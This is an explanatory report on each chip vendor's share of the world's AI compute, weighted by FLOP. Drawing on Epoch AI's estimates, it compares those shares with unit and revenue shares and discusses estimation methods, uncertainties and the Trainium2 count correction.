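# Share of installed AI compute by chip vendor, weighted by FLOP

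## Three ways to count chips: by unit, by revenue and by FLOP

A chip vendor's share of AI compute is the fraction of the world's AI computing power that comes from chips it designed, with each chip weighted by how much arithmetic it can do. These chips are AI accelerators, data-centre processors built for the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work of training AI models and running them afterwards (inference). Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures* that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is largely a long sequence of such multiplications. Each matrix multiplication breaks down into many identical steps of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, and an accelerator performs many thousands of these steps at once. Google's TPU v4 does this on grids of 128 by 128 cells, where each cell takes numbers from its neighbours,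 multiplies, adds and passes the result along, so the chip has to fetch less from memory (described on the technical blog youngju.dev, 2026).

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication, though the counts below also include whole-number arithmetic. A chip's speed is the number of operations it can perform each second, written FLOP/s. A FLOP share compares speeds, so it measures capacity, not how much of that capacity the owners use.

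Nvidia, the largest vendor, sells graphics processors (GPUs) to cloud companies and AI developers. AMD competes for the same customers with its Instinct line. Google and Amazon design custom chips, the TPU and Trainium, mainly for their own data centres. Huawei's Ascend is the leading Chinese family. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which launched the research organisation Epoch AI's public estimates in January 2026, covers these five vendors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now also covers Cambricon, a smaller Beijing firm. Other designers, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and the start-up Cerebras, have low or unknown volumes. OpenAI joined them in 2026, when Broadcom, a chip company that helps others turn their designs into products, began shipping OpenAI's first custom chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

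"Vendor" here means the chip's designer, which is often not the company that manufactures it, owns it or runs models on it. Google designs the TPU's architecture, Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chip. Google presumably owned every TPU made up to the end of 2025, but outside customers such as Anthropic rent them. The roles are more divided for Nvidia chips. When OpenAI rents a cluster of them from Microsoft, Nvidia is the vendor, Microsoft the owner and OpenAI the user. Nvidia seems to own very little of its hardware, and even its cloud service runs mostly on capacity that it rents back from others. In 2025, Google's vendor share therefore represented compute that Google held, while Nvidia's was spread over hundreds of buyers' data centres. Because of these differences, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* belongs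 to a set of separate databases for sales, owners and users.

### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ greatly in computing power, which a plain count ignores. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

In that definition, "peak" means the maximum on the specification sheet, which real workloads seldom reach. "Dense" means that the chip works through every number in the matrix; vendors often advertise a higher "sparse" speed that depends on skipping zeros. "8-bit" means that each number is represented by 8 bits. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it believes major labs now widely use such formats for training as well as inference, and it accepts either floating-point or integer versions. An H100 performs about 1,980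 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second. Google's TPU v5e performs 394 trillion, so it counts as 0.20 H100e.

The FLOP share of a vendor then follows. Suppose that vendors sell n chips of each model, and that one chip of that model is worth h H100e:

FLOP share of vendor v = (sum of n × h over v's models) ÷ (sum of n × h over all vendors' models)

The three measures use the same formula and differ only in how they weight each chip. The FLOP share weights a chip by h, the unit share by 1, and the revenue share by the chip's price.

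The sum can cover the chips sold in a period (a flow) or all chips sold up to a date (a stock). Recent sales make up most of the stock because the compute sold each quarter has been growing quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, 2026) estimates that it has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In practice, "all vendors" means the vendors that Epoch AI tracks. Epoch AI estimates that the rest probably account for less than 10% of the world's stock. If they accounted for a full 10%, a vendor with 60% of the tracked compute would have 54% of the total.

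H100e is a theoretical measure. In practice, memory and the links between chips often determine how fast a model runs, so *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips on those as well.

### One quarter, counted three ways

In January 2026 Epoch AI published a chip-by-chip table with an analysis of growth in computing capacity. Its last complete quarter is July to September 2025. The table below uses Epoch AI's figures, except that it lists 325,000 Trainium2 chips for Amazon instead of 575,000. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI later cut its Trainium2 total sharply after a disclosure from Amazon. The 325,000 is half of the roughly 650,000 chips that Epoch AI now assigns to the second half of 2025.

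| Chip | Units sold | H100e per chip | Price per chip | Spending per H100e |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H100/H200 | 127,000 | 1.00 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 17,000 | 0.15 | $12,000 | $80,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 347,000 | 2.53 | $37,000 | $14,600 |
| Nvidia B300 | 541,000 | 2.53 | $43,000 | $17,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | 729,000 | 0.93 | $4,100 | $4,400 |
| Google TPU v7 | 51,000 | 2.33 | $11,700 | $5,000 |
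| Amazon Trainium2 | 325,000 | 0.67 | $4,000 | $5,900 |
| AMD MI300X | 46,000 | 1.32 | $12,500 | $9,500 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,000 | 1.32 | $15,000 | $11,400 |
| AMD MI350X | 36,000 | 2.33 | $23,500 | $10,100 |
| AMD MI355X | 12,000 | 2.54 | $27,500 | $10,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 50,000 | 0.34 | $15,000 | $44,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 150,000 | 0.77 | $20,000 | $26,100 |

Google, for example, has 21% of the FLOP-weighted total. Its 729,000 TPU v6e chips, at 0.93 H100e each, equal about 677,000 H100e, and its 51,000 TPU v7 chips, at 2.33 each, add about 119,000. Together they make 796,000 of the five vendors' 3.72 million H100e. The same formula gives the other vendors' shares below. All the shares are calculated from Epoch AI's data, but Epoch AI did not publish them in this form.

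| Vendor | Units (thousands) | H100e (thousands) | Spending ($ billion) | Unit share | FLOP share | Revenue share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia | 1,032 | 2,373 | 39.48 | 42% | 64% | 79% |
| Google | 781 | 796 | 3.56 | 32% | 21% | 7% |
| Amazon | 325 | 219 | 1.30 | 13% | 6% | 3% |
| AMD | 114 | 203 | 2.06 | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Huawei | 200 | 132 | 3.75 | 8% | 4% | 7% |
| Total | 2,452 | 3,723 | 50.16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

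Google is three quarters of Nvidia's size by units, a third by FLOP and an eleventh by revenue. Nvidia therefore looks like a near-monopolist by revenue, while Google seems to have almost caught up by units. Huawei is level with Google by revenue but comes last by FLOP.

The first two share columns differ because some vendors' chips are more powerful than others'. The average chip sold that quarter, across all vendors, was equivalent to 1.5 H100e. Nvidia's chips averaged 2.3, since most of those it sold were from the new Blackwell generation (the B200 and B300). Its FLOP share is therefore about one and a half times its unit share. Google's chips averaged 1.0, and Amazon's and Huawei's about 0.7.

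The numbers are estimates, and Amazon's in particular could change. Using Epoch AI's original figure of 575,000 chips, Amazon would have had 21% of the units and 10% of the FLOP, and Nvidia's share of the FLOP would have fallen to 61%. The two largest vendors would still have ranked in the same order, by a wide margin.

The next quarter, October to December 2025, was similar. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia at 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the five-vendor total, followed by Google at 976,000, AMD at 226,000, Amazon at 221,000 and Huawei at 132,000. Google's share works out to 22%. Amazon's figure corresponds to about 328,000 Trainium2 chips, which gives some support to the 325,000 entered above.

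Counting by unit misses growth that comes from more powerful chips. Venkat Somala and Josh You estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026) that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, barely more than the 781,000 it shipped a year earlier. But the 2026 chips provided computing power equal to about 2 million H100s, two and a half times the 2025 figure.

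Counting by unit can also mislead within a single vendor's sales. Nvidia's H20 is a heavily cut-down version of its H100 generation, made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. In the last quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI's table, the H20 made up 27% of the Nvidia chips sold, 14% of the spending on them and only 4% of their computing power.

### What an H100-equivalent costs

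Revenue share differs from FLOP share when one vendor's compute costs more than another's. Buyers paid about $25,000 for an H100 and about $15,000 for the same capacity in B200s. That capacity cost Google $4,400 in TPU v6e chips and Amazon about $6,000 in Trainium2 chips. Across all the chips each vendor sold in the quarter, average spending per H100e was about $16,600 for Nvidia and $4,500 for Google.

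Most of this gap seems to come from where in the supply chain the price is measured, and much less from differences between the chips. Nvidia and AMD sell to outside customers, so Epoch AI uses the price those customers pay, which includes the vendor's profit. Nobody bought a TPU from Google in 2025, so Epoch AI uses what Google paid Broadcom and leaves out whatever Google earned by renting the chips out.

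The margins are known only roughly. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%. Epoch AI puts Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs at around 60%, so a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 sells to Google for $2,500. Amazon pays a smaller markup. It owns the chip designer Annapurna Labs, and its outside design partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn far less from Trainium than Broadcom does from the TPU.

Comparing production costs instead of prices removes the vendors' margins. Using bill-of-materials models, Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce and a TPU v6e $1,600 to $1,900. Per H100e, that is about $2,500 for Nvidia's chip and $1,900 for Google's. Prices per H100e differ by a factor of more than three, but production costs differ by a factor of only about 1.3. The comparison is rough, partly because the Nvidia prices also include some server equipment, but it suggests that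 Nvidia's 79% share of spending reflects its pricing power more than how much of the world's compute it supplies.

The revenue shares will also shift for reasons unrelated to computing power. Google and Broadcom have begun to sell TPUs directly to outside customers such as Anthropic, and Epoch AI plans to adjust its chip cost figures to the average price paid by all TPU customers. If those outside customers pay more than Google does, Google's revenue share will rise even if the type and number of chips stay the same.

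Buyers pay for some real benefits that FLOP doesn't measure. The B200 and B300 have the same H100e value in the table, but the B300 costs $6,000 more, apparently mainly because it has about 100 GB more memory.

A revenue share overstates how much compute Chinese vendors supply, because their chips cost more per H100e. Huawei's compute cost about $28,000 per H100e that quarter, well above Nvidia's average, and the little H20 capacity still on sale cost $80,000. Cambricon's main chip, the Siyuan 590, sold for about $8,500 in 2025 and provides 0.26 H100e, which works out to nearly $33,000 per H100e. Epoch AI links the rise in Cambricon's prices that year to the US ban on H20 exports, which removed one of the last strong alternatives for Chinese buyers. Scarcity would explain Huawei's high prices too, though these are round estimates and deserve less weight.

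### How the number format changes the count

Multiplying numbers with fewer bits takes less circuitry, so most accelerators run twice as fast in 8-bit formats as in 16-bit ones. Vendors' shares stay the same if every chip speeds up by the same factor, which is why Epoch AI argues that the choice of format rarely matters. For the same reason, shares usually differ little between H100e and total processing performance, the measure used in US export controls, which multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the numbers.

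The exceptions are chips whose speed does not double when they go from 16 bits to 8. Google's TPU v4 performs 275 trillion operations a second at either precision, according to youngju.dev. An H100 performs about 989 trillion at 16 bits and twice that at 8, so a TPU v4 is worth 0.28 of an H100 at 16 bits and 0.14 at 8. Its successor, the TPU v5e, does double, from 197 to 394 trillion, and is worth 0.20 of an H100 at either precision.

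How the TPU v4 is counted has little effect on today's totals, since Google stopped buying it in 2023, but it matters for the early data. In the first quarter of 2023, when Epoch AI's table covers only Nvidia and Google, Google has 21% of the compute sold, measured at 8-bit precision. Counting the TPU v4 at its 16-bit value would raise that to 31%.

The Chinese chips are harder to weight. Published figures for the Siyuan 590 are 345 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 512 trillion at 8, so compared with a chip that doubles its speed at 8 bits, it would count for a third more at 16 bits. Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed for the Ascend 910C, and Epoch AI assumes that it is twice the 16-bit speed. If the chip were no faster at 8 bits, Huawei's FLOP share in the quarter above would fall from 4% to 2%.

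Counting at 4 bits can matter more, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips gain speed again at that width and older chips such as the H100 do not. IFP, a think tank in Washington, estimates that without chip exports or smuggling to China, the United States would have a 21-fold to 49-fold lead over China in AI compute produced in 2026. That range depends entirely on whether Blackwell chips are counted at 8 bits or at 4. Doubling the weight of the two Blackwell models in the quarter above, with every other chip unchanged, would raise Nvidia's share from 64% to 77%. This illustration is probably unfair to Nvidia's rivals, because some of their chips have 4-bit modes too.

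Estimates from different years can be hard to compare because they may use different number formats. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the compute owned by the largest technology companies used 16-bit speeds, with the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second. It also covered only Nvidia and Google chips and treated every Nvidia chip sold from 2023 onwards as an H100. Its H100-equivalents are therefore not quite the same unit as those in the 2026 database.

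## How the number of chips from each vendor is estimated

Vendors rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI works out many of its counts from money. It takes a vendor's revenue from AI chips, estimates what fraction came from each model, and divides by the model's average price:

units of a chip model = AI chip revenue × share of revenue from that model ÷ average price

If a vendor earned $10 billion in a quarter, half of it from a chip priced at $25,000, it sold 200,000 of those chips. An error in the revenue, the chip's share of it, or the price causes an error in the count. For example, if the assumed price is 10% too high, the estimated count is about 9% too low.

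Nvidia discloses the most. It reports its AI chip revenue and tells investors much about the mix of chip models, so the main unknown is price. AMD reports its AI chips together with other products, and Epoch AI must infer Google's spending on TPUs from Broadcom's accounts. For Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, Epoch AI relies mainly on unit counts from the companies or analysts.

### Nvidia

Nvidia splits the revenue of its data-centre division into networking equipment and "compute", which is mostly AI chips and the servers that contain them. Compute brought in $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and $111.0 billion in the three quarters after that. Epoch AI attributes 95% to 99% of this revenue to hardware and the rest to software and cloud services.

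For example, Nvidia reported $11 billion of revenue from its new Blackwell generation in the fiscal quarter that ended on 26 January 2025. Dividing that by $37,000, Epoch AI's typical price for a B200, gives about 297,000 chips. Roughly 70% of the fiscal quarter fell in 2024, and Epoch AI assumes a constant rate of sales within each period, so about 210,000 of the chips count toward the last calendar quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's full model, which also subtracts software revenue, gives 201,000.

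Price is the weakest input, because most Blackwell chips reach customers in racks of 72 that also contain ordinary processors, cables and switches. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a rack costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, while the bank HSBC estimates $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Some of that money counts as networking revenue, and some goes to other companies that assemble the servers. Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200, which it describes as "a somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower range.

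Shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a direct check on Epoch AI's model. Huang said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025. His Blackwell figure counts dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and each Blackwell package holds two, so it equals 3 million chips by the usual count. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips for the same period.

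The Hopper match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI took Huang's number into account when it set its prices. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a bug that had made its Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper count above what Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the total back to almost what it had been. Epoch AI still attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, whereas Huang put revenue from the 4 million chips at $100 billion, or $25,000 each.

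Blackwell is the more independent test, and the model's estimate of 2.54 million chips falls 15% short. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, since 2.54 million chips would be about 5 million dies. Even the upper ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty intervals for every Blackwell entry add up to only 2.97 million chips. Epoch AI suggests that it may have credited too much revenue to Hopper, set its Blackwell prices too high, or missed sales of cheaper variants. Correcting for the same shortfall in the third quarter of 2025 would raise Nvidia's FLOP share modestly, from 64% to 67%.

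### Google

Google does not say how many TPUs it buys, but Broadcom reports its revenue from AI chips, which was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024. Broadcom's management said that custom accelerators made up 65% to 70% of that, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion, and networking chips the rest. Broadcom's other main accelerator customer that year was Meta, which spent about $987 million. (That figure is public only because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board.) Subtracting Meta's spending leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google.

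For 2025 the evidence is less direct. Broadcom's AI chip revenue rose to $20 billion, of which about $13 billion came from accelerators. Google probably accounted for around $12 billion of that. Its capital spending grew by roughly 75%, which would imply $12 billion to $13 billion if TPU purchases grew at the same rate, and outside analysts estimated $11 billion to $13 billion.

TPUs had no market price in those years, so Epoch AI builds one from the cost of production. It adds up the cost of the main die, the memory, TSMC's packaging (which joins the two), and the power circuitry and testing. It then allows for Broadcom's profit:

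price to Google = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

Epoch AI's central estimate of the margin is 60%, but it considers 50% to 65% plausible, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make could sell for $2,000 to about $2,860. A fixed budget buys 30% fewer chips at the highest margin than at the lowest. The production costs are uncertain too. Epoch AI's median price for the TPU v7 is $12,000, close to what The Information reported, but one semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000. The same budget would buy 50% more chips at that price.

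Epoch AI combines these uncertainties with a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run draws a random value for every input (Google's spending, each chip's cost, Broadcom's margin, the mix of models) from the range that Epoch AI finds plausible, then calculates the number of chips. After many runs, the median result becomes the published estimate, and the middle 90% of results become the interval. For the TPU v6e in the third quarter of 2025, the median is 729,000 chips and the interval runs from 563,000 to 921,000. The interval reflects only the uncertainty that Epoch AI included in the input ranges, so it will be wrong if one of those ranges is wrong.

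The estimated mix of TPU versions is based largely on conversations with industry experts, and it affects total FLOP far more than the number of chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its model to assume that Google moved to new generations faster, and slightly lowered its range for Broadcom's margin. The estimated number of TPUs rose by 5% and spending by 3%, but computing power rose by 36%. A v6e costs about one and a half times as much as the older v5e and is more than four times as fast, so shifting a small part of the budget from the v5e to the v6e adds a lot of compute.

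### AMD, Huawei and Cambricon

AMD reports revenue from its Instinct AI chips together with revenue from its server processors. It has disclosed that Instinct earned more than $5 billion in 2024, and that quarterly revenue from its MI300 chips first passed $1 billion that spring. Epoch AI estimates the other quarters from those two figures. It has less information for 2025. In the third quarter, AMD's data-centre revenue was $4.34 billion, and Epoch AI's estimates of Instinct's share range from 35% to 53%. Prices also vary, from the roughly $10,000 that Microsoft reportedly pays for an MI300X to about $15,000. The estimates for some models are therefore very uncertain. AMD could have sold between 8,000 and 36,000 MI325X chips that quarter.

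Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and relies on chip counts from other sources, which disagree widely. The table compares Epoch AI's 2025 figures with those of SemiAnalysis, the research firm Bernstein and the US Commerce Department. The last column uses Epoch AI's weights of about 0.34 H100e per Ascend 910B and 0.77 per 910C.

| Estimate for 2025 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | H100e |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
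| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 550,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 |
| Commerce Department | 200,000 for both | | at most 150,000 |

Epoch AI leans towards SemiAnalysis because its work is much more detailed. Epoch AI suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely within China, whereas Huawei had also been using imported memory and dies from TSMC. This choice is reasonable, but Epoch AI's 90% interval for Huawei's 2025 compute, 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, excludes both Bernstein's count and the government's. Epoch AI also divides Huawei's annual total evenly between the four quarters, so the quarterly figures don't show when during the year Huawei's sales rose or fell.

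Cambricon's annual report gives sales of 117,436 chips in 2025, including small, cheap ones for devices outside data centres. The small chips brought in 3.39 million yuan. At an estimated 471 yuan each, that is about 7,200 chips, which leaves roughly 110,000 of the Siyuan 590. Epoch AI's 2024 figure of about 25,000 also fits other evidence: Cambricon's largest customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, provided 79% of its revenue that year, and independent reports put ByteDance's purchases at around 20,000 chips. The number of chips is therefore more certain than their speed, for which there are few public specifications. At 0.26 H100e per chip, Cambricon's 2025 sales come to about 29,000 H100e, around a twentieth of Huawei's.

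### Amazon and the Trainium2 correction

Epoch AI's original count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was too high by about 1.1 million. Amazon had not published a total when Epoch AI released its database on 8 January 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) therefore began its estimate with two large data centres that Amazon had for Anthropic in Indiana and Mississippi, part of a programme called Project Rainier. Satellite data and Amazon's statements suggested that the two sites held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips around the end of 2025.

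You et al. then guessed what fraction of all Trainium2 chips that represented. It had to be well below the total, because Anthropic was already using Trainium before the sites opened and Amazon also ran its own services on the chips. But it had to be large, because Anthropic was the only big outside customer and Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2 had jumped by 150% in a single quarter as Project Rainier came online. They settled on about half, which gave an estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

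Morgan Stanley had forecast a lower number, 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips produced in 2025, using data on TSMC's packaging capacity. You et al. thought this now looked like an underestimate, given how many chips they believed were already at the two sites.

On 5 February 2026 Amazon announced that Trainium2 was "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed". "Landed" could mean delivered or already running. Amazon also said "over 1.4M" on its earnings call, and the figure seems to describe early February, not the end of December. Epoch AI suggests the figure could be off by perhaps 10%. On 23 March, Epoch AI cut its total from 2.5 million to 1.4 million.

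Both steps of the original estimate were wrong. Epoch AI now thinks the two sites held about 1.03 million chips at the end of 2025. Combining that figure with the old assumption that the sites held roughly half of all Trainium2 chips would have given a total of 2.0 million. The rest of the error came from that assumption, since the sites turned out to hold about three quarters. Morgan Stanley's forecast was about right, since Epoch AI now assigns 1.1 million chips to 2025 and 300,000 to 2024. The data-centre method still gives a high estimate with updated inputs, at 1.9 million chips with an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million.

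The new total also looks plausible given estimates of power use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates that 1.4 million chips would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. If Trainium2 made up half of Anthropic's estimated 1.4 gigawatts, or 0.7 gigawatts, Anthropic was using 58% of Amazon's Trainium2 capacity. That is between the share of chips at the Indiana site alone (about half) and the share at both sites.

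The table shows the effect of the correction on the third quarter of 2025, the quarter used earlier to compare the three ways of counting. The correction lowers estimated Trainium2 sales from 575,000 chips to about 325,000.

| Share in Q3 2025 | Nvidia, old count | Nvidia, corrected | Amazon, old count | Amazon, corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Units | 38% | 42% | 21% | 13% |
| FLOP | 61% | 64% | 10% | 6% |
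| Revenue | 77% | 79% | 4% | 3% |

Unit shares move the most because Trainium2 is fairly slow and cheap. Nvidia's FLOP share changes by only three points, but Amazon's falls by about two fifths.

Little is known about how many of Amazon's other chips there are. As of February 2026, Epoch AI left out Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, for lack of evidence. Its estimate for the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips in 2024 ranges from 200,000 to 1 million. These chips are about 30% as fast as Trainium2, so even 1 million of them would make up only about a fifth of Amazon's total compute.

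### How large the errors could be

Epoch AI gives 90% intervals where it can, and most extend about a factor of 1.5 in either direction from the median. Nvidia's intervals are narrower, such as 461,000 to 638,000 chips for the B300 in the third quarter of 2025. Chips that have just gone into production are harder to estimate, and the interval for the TPU v7 that quarter runs from 24,000 to 78,000. The January 2026 data had no interval for Trainium2, and Epoch AI warned readers not to take Huawei's intervals too literally.

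This affects vendor shares less than one might expect. Nvidia's FLOP share would be 60% if all its entries for that quarter were at the bottom of their intervals and every other vendor's were at their medians, and 67% if all Nvidia's entries were at the top. The same calculation for Google gives a range of 16% to 26%.

But the intervals seem too narrow. Amazon's disclosed figure for Trainium2 was well below the estimated range of 2 to 3 million, and Nvidia's figure for Blackwell was just above the top of Epoch AI's intervals. Overcounting Amazon's chips and undercounting Nvidia's both made Nvidia's share look smaller than it was. Two cases are not enough to establish a general bias, but they suggest that Nvidia's true share is more likely to be above the estimate than below it.

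The estimate for Huawei is probably now the least certain among the larger vendors, because the available counts of its 2025 chips imply amounts of compute that differ by more than a factor of three. Epoch AI says it is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon, but its description of the Amazon evidence seems to predate the March correction, and Amazon's total is now based on a company disclosure.

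Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes another test of the counts, which converts them into the memory, packaging and silicon wafers that the chips would have required and compares the results with industry estimates of supply. The test covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025, and excludes the Chinese companies. It could expose a total that was too high for the factories to have produced, but it is less useful for finding errors in how that total divides between vendors.

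### Chips outside the count

Epoch AI judges that the missing vendors hold less than 10% of the world's AI compute. It bases this on fairly light research on each company, supply-chain data, and the reasoning that people would have heard about another vendor as large as AMD.

Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips. Most of them are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Microsoft has deployed some of its own Maia chips but has published little about them. Intel forecast sales of 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each with roughly the same rated performance as an H100. Those sales would have been only about 2% of the more than 10 million H100e that the tracked vendors sold that year. Intel probably sold fewer than it forecast, since it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in mid-2025.

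The start-up Groq told investors to expect $500 million of revenue in 2025, before Nvidia absorbed much of the company. Cerebras, another start-up, has a major contract with OpenAI but has disclosed little about its shipments. Epoch AI also leaves out gaming GPUs and counts Nvidia's L40, a lower-grade data-centre chip, as zero.

These omissions could grow, since the chip families in Epoch AI's published method do not include OpenAI's new chip.

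### TPU sales to outside customers

A TPU that Anthropic buys still counts towards Google's vendor share because Google designed it, but such sales make the number of TPUs harder to estimate. In 2024, Epoch AI could isolate Google's spending by subtracting one other large customer's spending from Broadcom's revenue. By September 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom was increasing shipments of TPUs to both Google and Anthropic, and of custom chips to OpenAI and Meta. It expected $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue in the following quarter, more than in all of fiscal 2025. A small error in dividing that revenue among customers would now change the estimate by a large number of chips. Anthropic may also pay a different price from Google, so the old cost model can't be assumed to apply.

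Demand for TPUs from outside Google is large. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic wanted at least 1 million. In October 2026 OpenAI said it planned to buy them too (Parekh 2026, *AI*), and Anthropic's stock-market filing showed about $400 billion of computing commitments tied to TPUs.

An estimate of Google's TPUs based on Broadcom's revenue would miss any that came from another supplier. Google is looking for other suppliers, according to TMTPost's *博通 AVGO：追不上英伟达，反遭 “小弟” 围猎？*, a Chinese analysis from July 2026. Josh You's count for the third quarter of 2026, up about 65% from the quarter before, covers only the TPUs that Broadcom shipped.

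## Each vendor's share of the stock, and who owns the chips

Nvidia chips made up about two thirds of the AI compute sold from 2022 through the end of 2025, and Google's TPUs made up a little under a fifth. The shares in the table are calculated from Epoch AI's chip-by-chip data, using the lower Trainium2 count and, for the last quarter of 2025, Voronoi's published figures.

| Vendor | Stock, end 2023 | Stock, end 2024 | Stock, end 2025 | Sold in 2024 | Sold in 2025 |
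|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia | 87% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 65% |
| Google | 13% | 14% | 18% | 14% | 21% |
| AMD | no data | 8% | 6% | 11% | 5% |
| Amazon | no data | 6% | 6% | 8% | 5% |
| Huawei | no data | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Total (million H100e) | 1.6 | 6.7 | 20.5 | 5.2 | 13.7 |

The total agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported "more than 15 million", but the Nvidia data behind that figure ended in late October. Since then, the new assumptions about TPU versions have added about 0.8 million H100e and the Trainium2 correction has removed about 0.7 million. Together these revisions barely change the total, but they raise Google's share of the stock by about four percentage points and lower Amazon's by about the same amount.

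### Why Nvidia's early shares look so high

Epoch AI's data start in early 2022 for Nvidia, in November 2022 for Google and in 2024 for the other three vendors. Nvidia has 100% of the compute in the first three quarters of 2022 because the data include no other vendor. Its 87% share at the end of 2023 is also too high, because the data still leave out three vendors.

Comparing only Nvidia and Google avoids part of the problem. Nvidia had 87% of their combined stock at the end of 2023 and 78% at the end of 2025, a fall of 9 points, compared with about 20 in the table. Some of the other 11 or so points reflect a real decline, since AMD's MI300X reached large volumes only in 2024, but nobody can say how much without earlier data.

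Epoch AI plays down the gap, saying that the three late additions accounted for less than 10% of total chip production in the first quarter of 2024. In its table, they made up 22% of the compute sold that quarter, even after the Trainium2 correction. They made up 8% of the accumulated stock, so the statement seems to refer to the stock rather than production.

Older estimates also suggest that Google's early share was higher than the table implies. The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power* reported an Epoch AI estimate that TPUs provided at least 600,000 H100e. Epoch AI put the TPUs' computing power in mid-2024 at about 30% of the total for Nvidia's chips. The newer data give 18% for the same date (0.47 million H100e for TPUs against 2.62 million for Nvidia). They leave out TPUs bought before November 2022, which probably explains much of the difference.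 The number format may also explain some of it, since 16-bit speeds favour the TPU v4.

The old and new estimates are closer for Nvidia. In February 2025, Epoch AI estimated that working Nvidia chips provided about 4 million H100e, after subtracting 7% for chips that had failed. Adding the failed chips back gives 4.3 million, compared with 4.7 million sold by the end of 2024 in the newer data.

### Whether Nvidia's share is falling

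Nvidia's share of new compute stayed between 63% and 66% in every quarter from the start of 2024, when the data begin to cover all five vendors, to the end of 2025. Google's share rose from 14% to 21%, while AMD's and Amazon's fell. AMD's decline is fairly clear, because the compute it sold grew by only about 25% in a year when the total grew 2.7-fold. Amazon's decline is doubtful, because nearly half of its 2024 compute comes from a speculative count of its older chips.

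Nvidia's share of the stock did fall in 2025, from 70% to 66%. The stock combines all past sales, so its share moves only part of the way towards the share of new sales:

new stock share = (old stock × old share + new sales × share of new sales) ÷ (old stock + new sales)

For 2025 this is (6.7 × 70% + 13.7 × 65%) ÷ 20.5, or 66%. Most of that decline comes from the gaps in the early data. If the count starts in 2024, Nvidia has 64% of the stock at the end of that year and 65% a year later.

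A real loss of market share would take time to appear in the stock. If total sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026 and Nvidia's share of them dropped to 55%, its share of the stock would still be about 59% at the end of the year. The lag would be longer if sales grew more slowly, because recent chips would make up less of the stock.

### Growth, and the jump in TPU shipments in 2026

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the compute sold each quarter had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), which is a doubling every 7 months. In a later analysis, Josh You and Isabel Juniewicz estimated a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, or a doubling every 9 months.

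The estimates differ mainly because they cover different periods. The compute sold rose almost sixfold from the last quarter of 2022 to the last quarter of 2023, as Nvidia's H100 arrived and demand surged after ChatGPT. It rose 2.9-fold over the next year, counting only Nvidia and Google to keep newly added vendors from inflating the result, and 2.4-fold over the year after that. The 3.3 figure is an average over the surge and the slower growth that followed, so 2.5 is the better guide to the current pace.

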